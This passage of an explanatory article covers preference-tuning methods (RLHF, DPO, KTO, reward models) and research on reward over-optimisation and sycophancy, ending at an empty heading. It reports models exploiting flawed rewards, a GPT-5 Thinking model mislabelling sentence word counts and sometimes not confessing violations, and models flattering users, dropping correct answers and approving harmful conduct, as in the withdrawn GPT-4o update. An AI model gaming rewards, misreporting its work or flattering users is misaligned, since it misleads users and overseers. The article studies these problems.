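The simplest method is to discard the badly rated answers and run SFT on the rest. OpenAI sold models trained this way and called the method FeedME, or "feedback made easy". *Benchmarking Generation and Evaluation Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2023) reproduces OpenAI's description of text-davinci-002, which the company tuned on human-written demonstrations and on model samples that raters had scored 7 out of 7 for overall quality. OpenAI trained the next version, text-davinci-003, with RLHF.

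Collecting the scores took little extra work. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the InstructGPT paper, shows a form on which raters scored each output for a prompt from 1 to 7, then ranked the outputs. One session could therefore supply both scores for a filter and rankings for a reward model.

Filtering wastes most of the ratings, though. In Stiennon and colleagues' Reddit experiment, only 20% of the larger supervised model's summaries got the top score, so a FeedME filter would have discarded the rest. The model also learns nothing from the discarded answers about what to avoid.

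Filtering also carries the raters' mistakes into the training data. If the model writes two answers to the tablet question, both will be wrong 9% of the time, and exactly one will be wrong 42% of the time. Raters pick the wrong answer in 62% of those mixed pairs. If the developer keeps the answers raters pick, about 35% of the training answers will wrongly recommend two tablets, up from 30% before filtering.

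*SuperHF* (2023) fine-tuned LLaMA 7B on the preferred response from each of 49,516 comparisons. Further training with RLHF raised the reward model's scores only slightly. Fine-tuning on the preferred responses may have already captured most of the available gain, or the RLHF setup may have been weak.

The source of the samples matters too. *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse* corrects an earlier post that blamed RLHF for text-davinci-002's tendency to give nearly the same answer repeatedly. That model was not trained with RLHF. But Jan Leike of OpenAI, when asked, said the samples rated 7 out of 7 that it was fine-tuned on came from a mix of previously trained models, with probably very few from base models. If some of those models had been trained with RLHF, text-davinci-002 may have learned the tendency from their samples through SFT.

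### Putting the score in the prompt

A developer can keep the bad answers in the training data by labelling them. In SteerLM, a method from 2023, each training prompt includes scores for the answer that follows, and the model learns to write answers that match the scores. After training, the developer puts high scores in the prompt to get good answers.

*HelpSteer* first trained a 13-billion-parameter model to predict people's scores for qualities such as correctness and verbosity, on a scale from 0 to 4. It used this model to label conversations, then ran SFT on them with the scores included. The method therefore needs only enough human ratings to train the labelling model. Each rating should be of a single response, ideally for several qualities.

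Separate scores are useful for the tablet question. If a pharmacist has scored correctness and patients have scored style, the developer can ask the model for an answer with a correctness score of 4. If the data has only an overall score from careless raters, asking for the best answer produces the polished one. But if the developer wants a combination of scores that is rare in the data, the model has few examples to learn from.

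Another weakness of SteerLM, according to *HelpSteer2*, is that its training doesn't check whether an answer matches the scores in its prompt. SteerLM 2.0 addresses this by having the trained model write several answers to each prompt, then using a KL divergence loss to move it towards the answers that best fit the requested scores.

The method can also change a model more than intended. In *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback* (2024), SteerLM drifted far from the SFT model, while DPO stayed much closer. SteerLM also had a very large perplexity, meaning its text was highly improbable by the measure used. The researchers built their own version of SteerLM, so the original might have done better. Researchers now seem to use SteerLM mostly for comparison, as in *Steerable by Design* (2026), which put a list of attributes and levels before each question.

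### Training a reward model

A reward model is usually a copy of the SFT model with an added layer that outputs one number for the whole response. To connect these numbers with people's choices, most developers use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952. It gives the probability that a rater prefers response A to response B as

P(A preferred) = *σ*(*r*<sub>A</sub> − *r*<sub>B</sub>)

where *r* is the reward and *σ*(*z*) = 1/(1 + *e*<sup>−*z*</sup>), a curve that rises from 0 to 1. The training loss for each pair is

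loss = −ln *σ*(*r*<sub>chosen</sub> − *r*<sub>rejected</sub>)

Suppose the reward model gives the plain answer 1.0 and the polished one 1.5. The gap of 0.5 corresponds to a 62% chance that a rater picks the polished answer. The loss is 0.47 if the rater picks the polished answer and 0.97 if the rater picks the plain one. If 62% of raters pick the polished answer, this gap gives the lowest average loss. Rewards of 11.0 and 11.5 would fit equally well, because the loss depends only on the difference.

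In *Lecture 2*, Lambert notes that developers typically train reward models for a single epoch because the models overfit easily. He also describes how Llama 2's developers used ratings of how much better one response was than the other, requiring a larger gap between the two rewards when the preference was stronger. They dropped this for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing improvements at scale.

Stiennon and colleagues found that doubling the number of comparisons raised their reward models' accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points, and doubling the model's size raised it by about 1.8. They also swapped the roles of the people in reference summaries, so that a summary might say the wrong person had ended a relationship. The 6.7-billion-parameter reward model scored the original higher than the altered version 97.2% of the time.

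The reward model did worse when the better summary was also shorter. People made small edits to improve summaries, and when an edit shortened the text, other people preferred the new version 76.4% of the time, but the reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time. A summariser trained on that reward can therefore get a higher reward by adding length that readers don't want.

In rejection sampling, the language model writes several answers and the developer runs SFT on the one with the highest reward. Lambert presents this as the simplest complete way to get from a pretrained model to a preference-tuned one using a reward model. In the tablet example, it is also riskier than keeping individual raters' choices. The reward model always scores the polished answer higher, so that answer is chosen whenever the language model writes it. This happens at least once in two attempts 51% of the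 time, and in four attempts 76% of the time. Only a narrow majority of raters preferred the polished answer, but rejection sampling treats their preference as unanimous.

### Reinforcement learning with a limit on drift

RLHF trains the model on its own answers as it writes them. The developer needs comparisons for the reward model and a supply of prompts, but no example answers at this stage. The aim is to maximise

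expected reward − *β* × KL(new model ‖ old model)

The old model is usually the SFT model, which stays frozen, and *β* sets how large the penalty is for moving away from it. The program scores each sampled answer as its reward minus *β* × ln(new probability ÷ old probability), then makes answers with above-average scores more probable.

The best possible solution has a simple form:

new probability = old probability × exp(reward ÷ *β*) ÷ *Z*

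*Z* is the number that makes the new probabilities add up to 1. With *β* at 1, the plain answer gets 0.7 × *e*<sup>1.0</sup> = 1.90 and the polished one gets 0.3 × *e*<sup>1.5</sup> = 1.34. Dividing by their sum gives 59% and 41%.

Training would stop when the polished answer's probability reaches 41%. At first the polished answer scores 1.5 and the plain one 1.0, so training makes the polished one more probable. As its probability grows, so does its penalty, and at 41% it scores 1.5 − 0.32 = 1.18. The plain answer is then less probable than it was in the old model, so it gets a bonus and scores 1.0 + 0.18 = 1.18. Because the two scores are equal, changing the probabilities in either direction would bring no gain.

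| | Wrong answer's probability | Average reward | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30% | 1.15 | 0 |
| *β* = 1 | 41% | 1.21 | 0.03 |
| *β* = 0.5 | 54% | 1.27 | 0.12 |
| *β* = 0.25 | 76% | 1.38 | 0.45 |

Further down the table, the reward is higher but the advice is worse. At a *β* of 0.25, the model recommends the double dose about as often as it would if the developer had trained it on the best of four samples.

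Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for the KL penalty. It stops the model from collapsing into a single kind of answer, and it keeps the model's answers similar to those the reward model was trained on. The penalty doesn't depend on whether an answer is true. It helps here only because the old model was usually right. If the old model had favoured two tablets, a strong penalty would have helped to preserve the error.

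RLHF takes a lot of computing power and is awkward to run. Stiennon and colleagues used PPO, an algorithm that also needs a value network to predict the reward an answer will receive. They kept this network separate so that its early training wouldn't damage the summariser. Training therefore involved four large networks: the model being trained, a frozen copy of the original, the reward model and the value network. Reinforcement learning for the 6.7-billion-parameter model took about 320 GPU-days.

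Implementation details also matter a great deal. In *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) list more than 20 of them. They describe their work as the first open reproduction of how OpenAI's results improved with model size, four years after the original. Their models with 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters did better than the 1.3-billion-parameter model OpenAI had released. According to Jiang and colleagues, recent work favours algorithms such as GRPO, which don't need a value network.

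### DPO: the same objective without a reward model

DPO removes the reward model and the sampling, so it needs only preference pairs and a frozen copy of the starting model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) derives the method from the RLHF solution, which gives the best new probabilities for a given reward. Reversing that solution gives the reward implied by the new probabilities.

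Taking logarithms of the solution and rearranging gives

reward = *β* × ln(new probability ÷ old probability) + *β* × ln *Z*

Calculating *Z* would mean adding up every answer the model could possibly write. But *Z* depends only on the prompt, so it is the same for both responses in a pair, and it disappears when one reward is subtracted from the other:

*r*<sub>chosen</sub> − *r*<sub>rejected</sub> = *β* × ln(new ÷ old, chosen) − *β* × ln(new ÷ old, rejected)

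The reward model's loss needs only this difference. Putting the right-hand side into that loss gives the DPO loss:

loss = −ln *σ*[*β* × ln(new ÷ old, chosen) − *β* × ln(new ÷ old, rejected)]

Every term is now a probability that the language model can calculate, so the developer can train on pairs almost as simply as in SFT. In the tablet example with *β* at 1, if the polished answer rises from 30% to 41% and the plain one falls from 70% to 59%, the expression in brackets is 0.32 + 0.18 = 0.5, the same gap as before. If many raters judge the pair and split 62 to 38, DPO ends at the same 41%, 54% or 76% as RLHF.

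Each training step makes the chosen response more probable and the rejected one less so. The size of the step depends on how wrong the model's current ordering of the two is. It starts at half its maximum, falls towards zero as the gap grows in favour of the chosen response, and rises if the gap favours the rejected one. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could cause a model's output to degenerate.

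In their experiments, with models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did at least as well as PPO at controlling sentiment, summarising posts and answering single questions. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) also describes DPO training as more stable.

The equivalence with RLHF is weaker in practice than in theory because most pairs have only one label. If a single rater chose the polished answer, the loss keeps falling as the gap widens, and no value of *β* makes it stop at 41%. How far the gap widens then depends on the learning rate, the number of epochs and what the model learns from the other pairs.

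The loss also depends only on the gap. Suppose a pharmacist relabels the pair correctly, and training cuts the plain answer from 70% to 35% and the polished one from 30% to 3%. The loss falls from 0.69 to 0.18, even though the correct answer is now half as likely. The remaining 62% has gone to answers nobody rated. Jiang and colleagues describe one remedy, which adds an SFT loss on samples from the base model to the DPO loss to reduce over-optimisation.

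DPO works best when the pairs resemble the model's own writing. If the pairs came from a different model, Rafailov and colleagues recommend first running SFT on the chosen responses and using the result as the old model. Even then, the pairs stay fixed while the model changes, so people never judge the new kinds of answer it learns to write. A developer can have the tuned model write new pairs and collect ratings on those, but this makes DPO more complicated.

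### KTO: learning from single thumbs

A chat service collects many thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings but few comparisons of two answers to the same question. Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO), which Ethayarajh and colleagues introduced in 2024, trains a model on these single ratings. It is named after two psychologists who studied how people weigh gains and losses.

KTO also uses the ratio of new to old probability, but compares it with the model's average drift instead of with a rejected response:

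*s* = *β* × [ln(new ÷ old) − average KL divergence]

The loss is 1 − *σ*(*s*) for a thumbs up and 1 − *σ*(−*s*) for a thumbs down. Training therefore makes the plain tablet answer more probable if it got a thumbs up and the polished one less probable if it got a thumbs down, even if the ratings come from different users who asked different questions. If users give nine times as many thumbs up as thumbs down, the developer can give each thumbs down more weight.

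The curve flattens at both ends, so ratings that strongly conflict with what the model has already learned have little effect in KTO. This gives some protection against careless ratings. But if the model has come to strongly favour the double dose, a pharmacist's thumbs down will also have little effect, whereas DPO would make its largest updates on pairs that the model ranks in the wrong order.

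Single ratings also depend on the difficulty of the question as well as the quality of the answer, whereas comparing a pair of answers holds the question constant. Users may give a thumbs up to nearly any reply about storing tablets and a thumbs down to a careful reply that a drug is unsuitable for them. For this reason, and because they can also reward flattery, thumbs ratings from ordinary users are a poor sole source of training data for medical advice.

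### When the reward rises and the answers get worse

In the tablet example, the reward model correctly predicts the raters' choices, but the raters are wrong. Training can also fail when the raters are right, because a reward model learns from a limited set of answers and can score unfamiliar ones inaccurately. A model trained to maximise the reward will tend to produce answers that the reward model scores too highly, a problem called over-optimisation.

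Stiennon and colleagues showed that optimising too strongly against a reward model can make summaries worse. Using an early version of their reward model, they trained a series of summarisers with weaker and weaker KL penalties, which allowed more optimisation, and asked people to compare the summaries with the human references. People liked the summaries more after a little optimisation. With further optimisation, the predicted preference kept rising while the real preference fell, and eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with people's choices.

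Replacing the reward model with a fixed formula doesn't solve the problem. When Stiennon and colleagues used ROUGE, the word-overlap score, to pick the best of many samples, quality peaked sooner and at a much lower level than with any of their reward models.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured the effect more systematically in 2022, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human ratings would have cost too much, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of people and trained smaller reward models on its choices. When they selected the best of *n* samples with a smaller model, the gold score followed

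gold score = *d* × (*a* − *b* × *d*)

where *d* is the square root of the KL divergence and *a* and *b* are fitted constants. The score rises, peaks at *d* = *a*/2*b*, then falls. Reinforcement learning gave a similar curve with a slower decline. Larger reward models, and more data to train them, reduced the damage. In their setup, a KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping early.

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a more recent experiment, in which researchers deliberately trained models on a reward from a weak judge model that was easy to fool. The answers improved according to the weak judge but got worse according to a stronger one. So newer models can still learn to exploit a flawed reward, at least when researchers set out to make that possible.

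A developer can't detect over-optimisation from the reward curve alone, because the reward keeps rising. The developer needs to save several checkpoints and have people compare their answers without knowing which checkpoint produced each one. If people prefer the answers from an earlier checkpoint, the developer should go back to it, or collect new ratings on the model's latest answers and retrain the reward model. For the leaflet assistant, a pharmacist should also check the doses, because the same careless raters would keep preferring later checkpoints even in blind comparisons.

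### A separate reward for honesty

Most rewards combine several qualities into one number, so a pleasant style can compensate for a false statement. OpenAI notes that some datasets reward a confident guess more than an admission of uncertainty. Its confessions method keeps the combined reward for the main answer and adds a second output with its own reward.

After answering, the model receives a system message requesting a report. In the report, the model lists the instructions and goals its answer should have met, assesses whether it met each one, and describes any uncertainties or difficult judgements. A separate reward model scores the report for completeness and accuracy. That score doesn't affect the reward for the main answer, and admissions in the report never reduce that reward.

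In the tablet example, the polished answer would keep its reward of 1.5. The model could then earn a second reward by reporting that it had contradicted the leaflet it was told to follow. Boaz Barak and colleagues at OpenAI compare this to an anonymous tip line where a wrongdoer can turn himself in, collect a reward and keep the proceeds of his wrongdoing (quoted in Willison, 2026).

OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke bad behaviour. In one example, the model had to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. It wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, but the counts were wrong. In its confession, it reported that it had not met the requirement.

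On average across these tests, the model broke its instructions and then failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. As OpenAI words it, this is a share of all responses, so the share of violations that the model failed to confess depends on how often it broke its instructions. That share would be about 9% if the model broke them half the time, and 44% if it broke them a tenth of the time.

The experiment with the weak judge gives stronger support for separating the rewards. The same kind of judge, just as easy to fool, scored the confessions, yet they became more accurate as the main answers got worse. By the end, the model confessed nearly every time it had failed to comply. OpenAI's explanation is that a true account with evidence is usually easier to produce than a false one that convinces a judge. This would also explain why the training worked without labels showing whether each answer had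 followed its instructions.

That explanation may not hold for harder tasks. A comment on the LessWrong post *Being honest in confessions is the path of least resistance* argues that a report of "this is fine" can be as hard to verify as the original answer. If so, a model that could predict which false reports would pass would have no clear incentive to be honest. OpenAI's tests don't settle this, because a judge could check for many of the violations, as with the word counts.

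Confessions also measure honesty rather than accuracy. OpenAI found that most missed confessions came from real confusion, such as a model not realising it had made a mistake. If the leaflet assistant had learned the wrong dose and had no leaflet in its prompt, it could sincerely report that its advice was correct. A confession doesn't fix the answer either, so the patient still gets the polished advice unless the developer's system reads the report and holds the answer back. OpenAI calls the work, which used relatively little computation and data, a proof of concept.

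### What open pipelines use

The best-documented open pipelines of 2025 and 2026, such as Olmo 3's, train on preferences with DPO or a similar method and use reinforcement learning mainly for tasks with checkable answers. In the September 2026 edition of his book, Lambert says that preference training mostly affects style, with a smaller gain in ability.

The methods also overlap. Jiang and colleagues found that the share of published projects combining SFT with reinforcement learning grew between 2023 and 2025. Filtering is still used to prepare SFT data. Besides the older methods, Lambert's book now covers on-policy distillation, where a model writes drafts and learns from a teacher model's judgement of them.

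Cost and available data explain much of this pattern. Tülu 3 used roughly a million prompts for SFT and another million for preference training, but only tens of thousands to a hundred thousand for reinforcement learning, because prompts with checkable answers are scarcer. A small team building a leaflet assistant could divide its training the same way on a smaller scale. It could teach clear and complete answers with DPO on pairs that a pharmacist has checked, and use reinforcement learning with a program that rewards answers giving the correct number of tablets.

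## Finding and reducing flattery of the user

Sycophancy means agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy or sound advice. Agreeing with a user who is right isn't sycophantic, such as when the user says a medicine's leaflet forbids a double dose and it does. A test for sycophancy therefore has to establish whether the user is right, or change only the user's opinion about the same question.

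### Three forms and their tests

| Form | What a user might write | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Echoing an opinion | "I think sugar-free syrups are a con. What do you think?" | Change only the stated opinion and see whether the answer changes |
| Dropping a correct answer | "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" | Object to correct answers and count how many the model abandons |
| Approving bad conduct | "I told my doctor I'd taken every tablet, to avoid a lecture. Fair enough?" | Compare the model's verdict with people's verdicts on the same conduct |

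Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, ran tests of the first two kinds on five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. They asked for comments on arguments, poems and mathematical solutions, and sometimes added that the user liked or disliked the text. The comments were more positive when the user liked the text and more negative when the user disliked it. On factual questions, accuracy fell by up to 27% when the user suggested a wrong answer, even with the caveat "I'm really not sure". Llama 2 was affected most.

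To test the second form, they waited for the assistant's answer and then objected without giving a reason. In one example, GPT-4 correctly named China as the largest rice producer in 2020, then apologised and switched to India. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied the third form in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly, choosing posts where the forum had voted that the poster was in the wrong. Eleven models, including GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, approved of the poster's actions in 51% of cases on average. The models also approved in 47% of cases where users described harmful acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature. The forum's voters could be mistaken about who was in the wrong,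 but the team got similar results with other groups of judges.

### What raters and users prefer

Sharma and colleagues looked for a cause of flattery in 15,000 pairs of responses from a public Anthropic dataset. They had GPT-4 compare each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and agreement with the user's views, then fitted a statistical model to predict from these features which response the rater had chosen. Agreement with the user was consistently among the best predictors. But no single feature changed a response's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points, and raters also favoured truthful responses.

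The researchers then wrote prompts around 266 common misconceptions. For each, they compared a persuasive, sycophantic reply that supported the misconception with a reply that corrected it and explained why. Crowd workers usually preferred the correction, but less often when the misconception was harder to recognise. On the hardest ones, the reward model Anthropic had used to train Claude 2 gave the sycophantic reply a higher score 45% of the time. When the correction gave no explanation, the reward model scored the sycophantic reply higher 95% of the time. This was a severe test, because the researchers had picked each sycophantic reply from 4,096 attempts and the crowd workers couldn't look anything up.

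The crowd workers were also judging somebody else's misconception, whereas Cheng and colleagues studied how people react to advice about their own behaviour, in three experiments with 2,405 participants. In two, people imagined themselves in a dispute and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of their actions. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with one of two models. Participants rated the approving replies 9% to 15% higher for quality. In the experiments that compared AI replies, they trusted the approving model 6% to 9% more and were 13% more inclined to use it again.

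Approval also made participants feel 25% to 62% more "in the right" about the conflict and 10% to 28% less willing to make amends. In letters to the other person, 75% of those who had received disapproving replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received approval. The study had no neutral reply, and all the participants were in the United States. Each participant saw only one kind of reply, so the ratings resemble a user's thumbs up more than a rater's choice between two responses.

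This difference matters because the preference for agreement depends heavily on who is choosing and how. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, examined three large sets of human choices. The table shows how often the preferred response agreed with the user more than the rejected one did, minus how often it agreed less, in percentage points.

| Dataset and who chose | All claims | Valid factual claims | Mistaken moral claims |
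|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, crowd workers playing the user | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena, visitors asking their own questions | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment, annotators in five countries | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

Much of the preference for agreement is harmless because the claims were correct. The worrying figure is the 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, where voters had usually made the mistaken claim themselves. The datasets also differ in their prompts and responses, so the comparison can't show how much of the gap comes from the voters' role.

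### How preference training amplifies agreement

A small bias in ratings can have a large effect after training, or none. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when it does. They start from the KL-limited RLHF solution, which weights each answer by exp(reward ÷ *β*). They then consider only prompts in which the user believes something false, and divide the model's answers into those that agree and those that correct the user. Training makes agreement more common on a prompt exactly when

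average of exp(reward ÷ *β*) over agreeing answers > average of exp(reward ÷ *β*) over correcting answers

With a strong penalty, this roughly compares the groups' average rewards, but with a weaker one, a few agreeing answers with very high rewards can decide the outcome.

Suppose a user of the leaflet assistant is sure that two tablets will make up for a missed one. The model corrects the user 80% of the time and agrees 20% of the time. Each correction earns a reward of 1. Three quarters of the agreeing answers are clumsy and earn 0, while the rest are charming and earn 3, so agreeing answers have a lower average reward, 0.75. With *β* at 10, training reduces agreement from 20% to 19.7%. With *β* at 1, it raises agreement to 35%, because the high reward for charming answers now has a much larger effect.

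If the reward model perfectly fits raters' choices between agreeing and correcting answers, the agreeing answers have the higher average reward exactly when the average log-odds of a rater choosing them is above zero. Raters can therefore prefer the agreeing answer in most pairs while the reward still favours correction. For example, if they choose the agreeing answer 60% of the time in three pairs but only 5% of the time in a fourth, the average log-odds is −0.43, so the correcting answers have the higher average reward.

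Shapira and colleagues tested how often public reward models score agreement with a user's wrong answer above correction. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected them. The agreeing answers got a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. Picking the highest-scoring answer from a larger number of samples made agreement more common on those questions and less common on the others.

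The overall effect of preference training therefore depends on the mix of prompts. This fits Sharma and colleagues' finding that selecting answers with Claude 2's reward model reduced two kinds of sycophancy, but reinforcement learning with the same reward model increased some kinds.

The proposed correction subtracts a penalty from the reward of any answer that agrees with a false belief:

penalty = *β* × ln(average for agreeing answers ÷ average for correcting answers)

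The averages are the same two as before, and the penalty is zero if the result is negative. In the tablet example with *β* at 1, the penalty is 0.75 and returns agreement to exactly 20%. Shapira and colleagues prove that, of all the models that agree no more often than the starting model, the corrected model is closest to the ordinary RLHF solution. A separate penalty for every prompt would be impractical, so they also derive a single penalty for all prompts with false beliefs. They didn't train a model with either version. The correction also doesn't reduce any sycophancy the model had before preference training.

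### OpenAI's GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, and withdrew it within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including to the use of memory and newer data. It also added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the thumbs ratings probably made the problem worse. The company called this an early assessment and gave no measurements of each change's effect. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI had said more simply that it had focused too much on short-term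 feedback.

The model generally did well on OpenAI's standard tests of mathematics, coding, chat and behaviour, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but others were more concerned with its tone and style. OpenAI's release checks did not include a test for sycophancy. The company released the model because users liked it, despite the testers' doubts, and later called this the wrong decision. The trial was unlikely to reveal the sycophancy because OpenAI measured success partly by thumbs ratings, the same kind of signal it had added to the training.

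The rollout began on Thursday, April 24 and finished the next day. By Sunday the problem was clear, and that night OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce it. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI then said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, allow behavioural problems to block a launch even when user trials looked good, give more weight to testers' impressions, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before its release.

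### Which stage sycophancy comes from

The GPT-4o case suggests that ratings can make a model more sycophantic, but not that they are the usual cause. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) ran three published tests on the checkpoints of three open models. In the first, SycEval, a user disputes correct answers to mathematical and medical questions with increasingly forceful arguments. In the second, a user describes their background and beliefs, then asks the model to choose between two positions. The third averages how often the model validates the user emotionally, avoids direct guidance or accepts the user's framing, so only part of it concerns bad conduct. Scores are percentages of sycophantic responses.

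| Test and model | Base | After SFT | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drops correct answer, SmolLM3 3B | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| Drops correct answer, Olmo 3 7B | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| Drops correct answer, Tülu 3 8B | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Echoes opinion, SmolLM3 3B | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| Echoes opinion, Olmo 3 7B | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
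| Echoes opinion, Tülu 3 8B | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
| Social, SmolLM3 3B | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| Social, Olmo 3 7B | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| Social, Tülu 3 8B | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

In every row, the SFT checkpoint scores at least 92% as high as the checkpoint after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. The strongest evidence against blaming ratings is the social scores, which rise by 27 to 35 points during SFT and then barely change.

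However, the 92% figure understates the effect of preference training on echoing opinions, because a model that ignored the user's views would still agree about half the time. Tülu 3's score for echoing opinions rose by 12.7 points during SFT and another 7.2 during DPO, so DPO contributed more than a third of the rise across the two stages. Olmo 3's largest increase on this test, 11.7 points, came in the final reinforcement learning stage, after preference training.

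Yang and colleagues also looked for a cause in the training data. They found a direction in each model's activations that separates agreeing with the user from disagreeing, then measured how strongly each dataset activates it. SFT and preference data had similar averages, but the models were trained on 7 to 43 times as many SFT examples as preference examples. The four highest-scoring datasets for each model were all SFT datasets, often ones written around personas. Some of these datasets may score highly because they resemble the prompts the researchers used to find the direction, in which users describe themselves. The preferred responses in the preference data also scored higher than the rejected ones for all three models, so the choices favoured sycophancy.

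In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers have been measuring two behaviours with different origins. They tested 13 checkpoints from five model families on multiple-choice questions, either putting a claim in the prompt before the question or objecting after the model answered.

Every base model already deferred to claims in the prompt, and deferred more to a professor than to a stranger who was usually wrong. Claims ranked nearly the same by influence in the tuned models. In ten comparisons between pairs of claims, repeated across models and datasets, the same claim had more influence on both the base and released tuned models in 196 of 200 cases.

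The tendency to give in to users in conversation mostly appeared after post-training. When the user objected without giving a reason, base models largely kept their correct answers, but every tuned checkpoint gave in more often than its base model. Tülu 3 gave in most often after SFT and less often after DPO, as in Yang and colleagues' results. In OLMo 2, an earlier model from the same institute as Olmo 3, the tendency grew at every stage.

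### Why the measurements conflict

Most tests count changed answers, but that count depends on both how strongly the user influences the model and how confident the model was at first. Yao and colleagues measure the two separately. They define a model's lead as the natural logarithm of the ratio of the probability of its own answer to the probability of the answer the user suggests. The push is how much the user's claim reduces this lead.

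Suppose a base model gives "one tablet" a probability of 0.6 and "two tablets" 0.2. The lead of the first answer, measured as the log of the ratio of the two probabilities, is ln 3, or 1.10. If a user's claim that "two tablets" is right reduces the lead by 1.5, the model changes its answer. After tuning, the probabilities are 0.95 and 0.01, so the lead is 4.55, and the answer stays the same even if the claim reduces the lead by 3. A test that counts changed answers would show less sycophancy, although the user's claim has twice as much influence. Yao and colleagues found that post-training made typical leads two to twenty times larger, usually with little gain in accuracy.

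The kind of objection also matters. Both teams tested Llama 3.1 8B, the base model of Tülu 3. In Yao and colleagues' test, it dropped no more than about 20% of its correct answers when the user simply objected, but it switched about half the time when the user named another answer. It dropped 59% in Yang and colleagues' test, where users also argued and cited sources. The two results conflict less because the objections differed. The answer format could also account for some of the difference, since Yang and colleagues used free-form answers and Yao and colleagues read the probabilities of single letters.

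Neither study shows where a commercial assistant's sycophancy comes from. The main experiments used models of at most 8 billion parameters, though Yao and colleagues found that claims in the prompt had similar effects on models of up to 72 billion. More importantly, much of the open models' SFT data came from frontier models that had already gone through preference training. If those models had learned to flatter from ratings, the open models could have learned it from their answers. The open models also trained on fixed preference data, whereas OpenAI had added ratings from a live service. The evidence supports the narrower claim that removing biased ratings from the last stages wouldn't be enough to make these open models candid.

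### Remedies at each stage

At the SFT stage, a developer can screen the example answers for flattery and add pairs in which the user is confidently wrong. For the leaflet assistant, the same question about a missed tablet could appear three times, with the user offering no opinion, a correct one and a mistaken one. The answer would give the same advice each time. Yang and colleagues recommend starting with the SFT data, but they didn't retrain a model on improved data, so they have no estimate of how much this would help.

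Instructions to raters have a measured effect, though only for model judges. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained copies of Llama 3.2 3B with rewards from a language model that followed different scoring guides. They had another model write a guide for each of 20 desirable qualities, such as supportiveness and social harmony, and paired each guide with one that prioritised the opposite quality. The social harmony guide rewarded avoiding corrections even when the user was factually wrong.

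After 1,000 training steps, models trained with the first set of guides agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of cases, those trained with the opposite guides in 36.9%, and one trained with a neutral guide in 37.9%. The gap between opposite guides was largest for supportiveness, at 6.0 points. The researchers had chosen the qualities most likely to have an effect, and 20 randomly chosen ones gave mixed results. Avoiding guides that reward agreement therefore seems worthwhile, but the opposite guides improved on the neutral one by only about one point.

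Changing the reward can do more if the new reward reliably identifies the truth. Sharma and colleagues had a model write 4,096 deliberately sycophantic replies to each misconception and used a reward model to pick the best. On the hardest misconceptions, about 75% of the replies picked by Claude 2's reward model still supported the misconception. With an ideal reward that always preferred the truth, the figure was about 25%, presumably because some sets of replies contained no correction. An easier change, adding a request for truthful answers to the conversation that the reward model scored, helped somewhat but much less than the ideal reward.

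Shapira and colleagues' penalty also needs a reliable way to detect agreement with a false belief. They cite earlier work that reduced sycophancy by subtracting an agreement score from the reward when a reward model picked the best of several answers. Under stronger optimisation, a model could learn to agree in ways the detector misses, such as accepting a user's framing without endorsing it outright.

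Developers can also reduce some sycophancy after training by changing what the model receives about the user. Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a short profile of the user before the question and tested 14 models. Inappropriate agreement rose in all of them, by an average of 7.0 points, with increases from 0.3 for Claude Opus 4.6 to 21.4 for GPT-4o mini. A profile of someone else had little effect. The increase complicates the plan in OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* to offer more personalization. The leaflet assistant could keep a record of a user's allergies, which affect the advice, but not of their opinions about medicine.

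### Keeping the model open to correction

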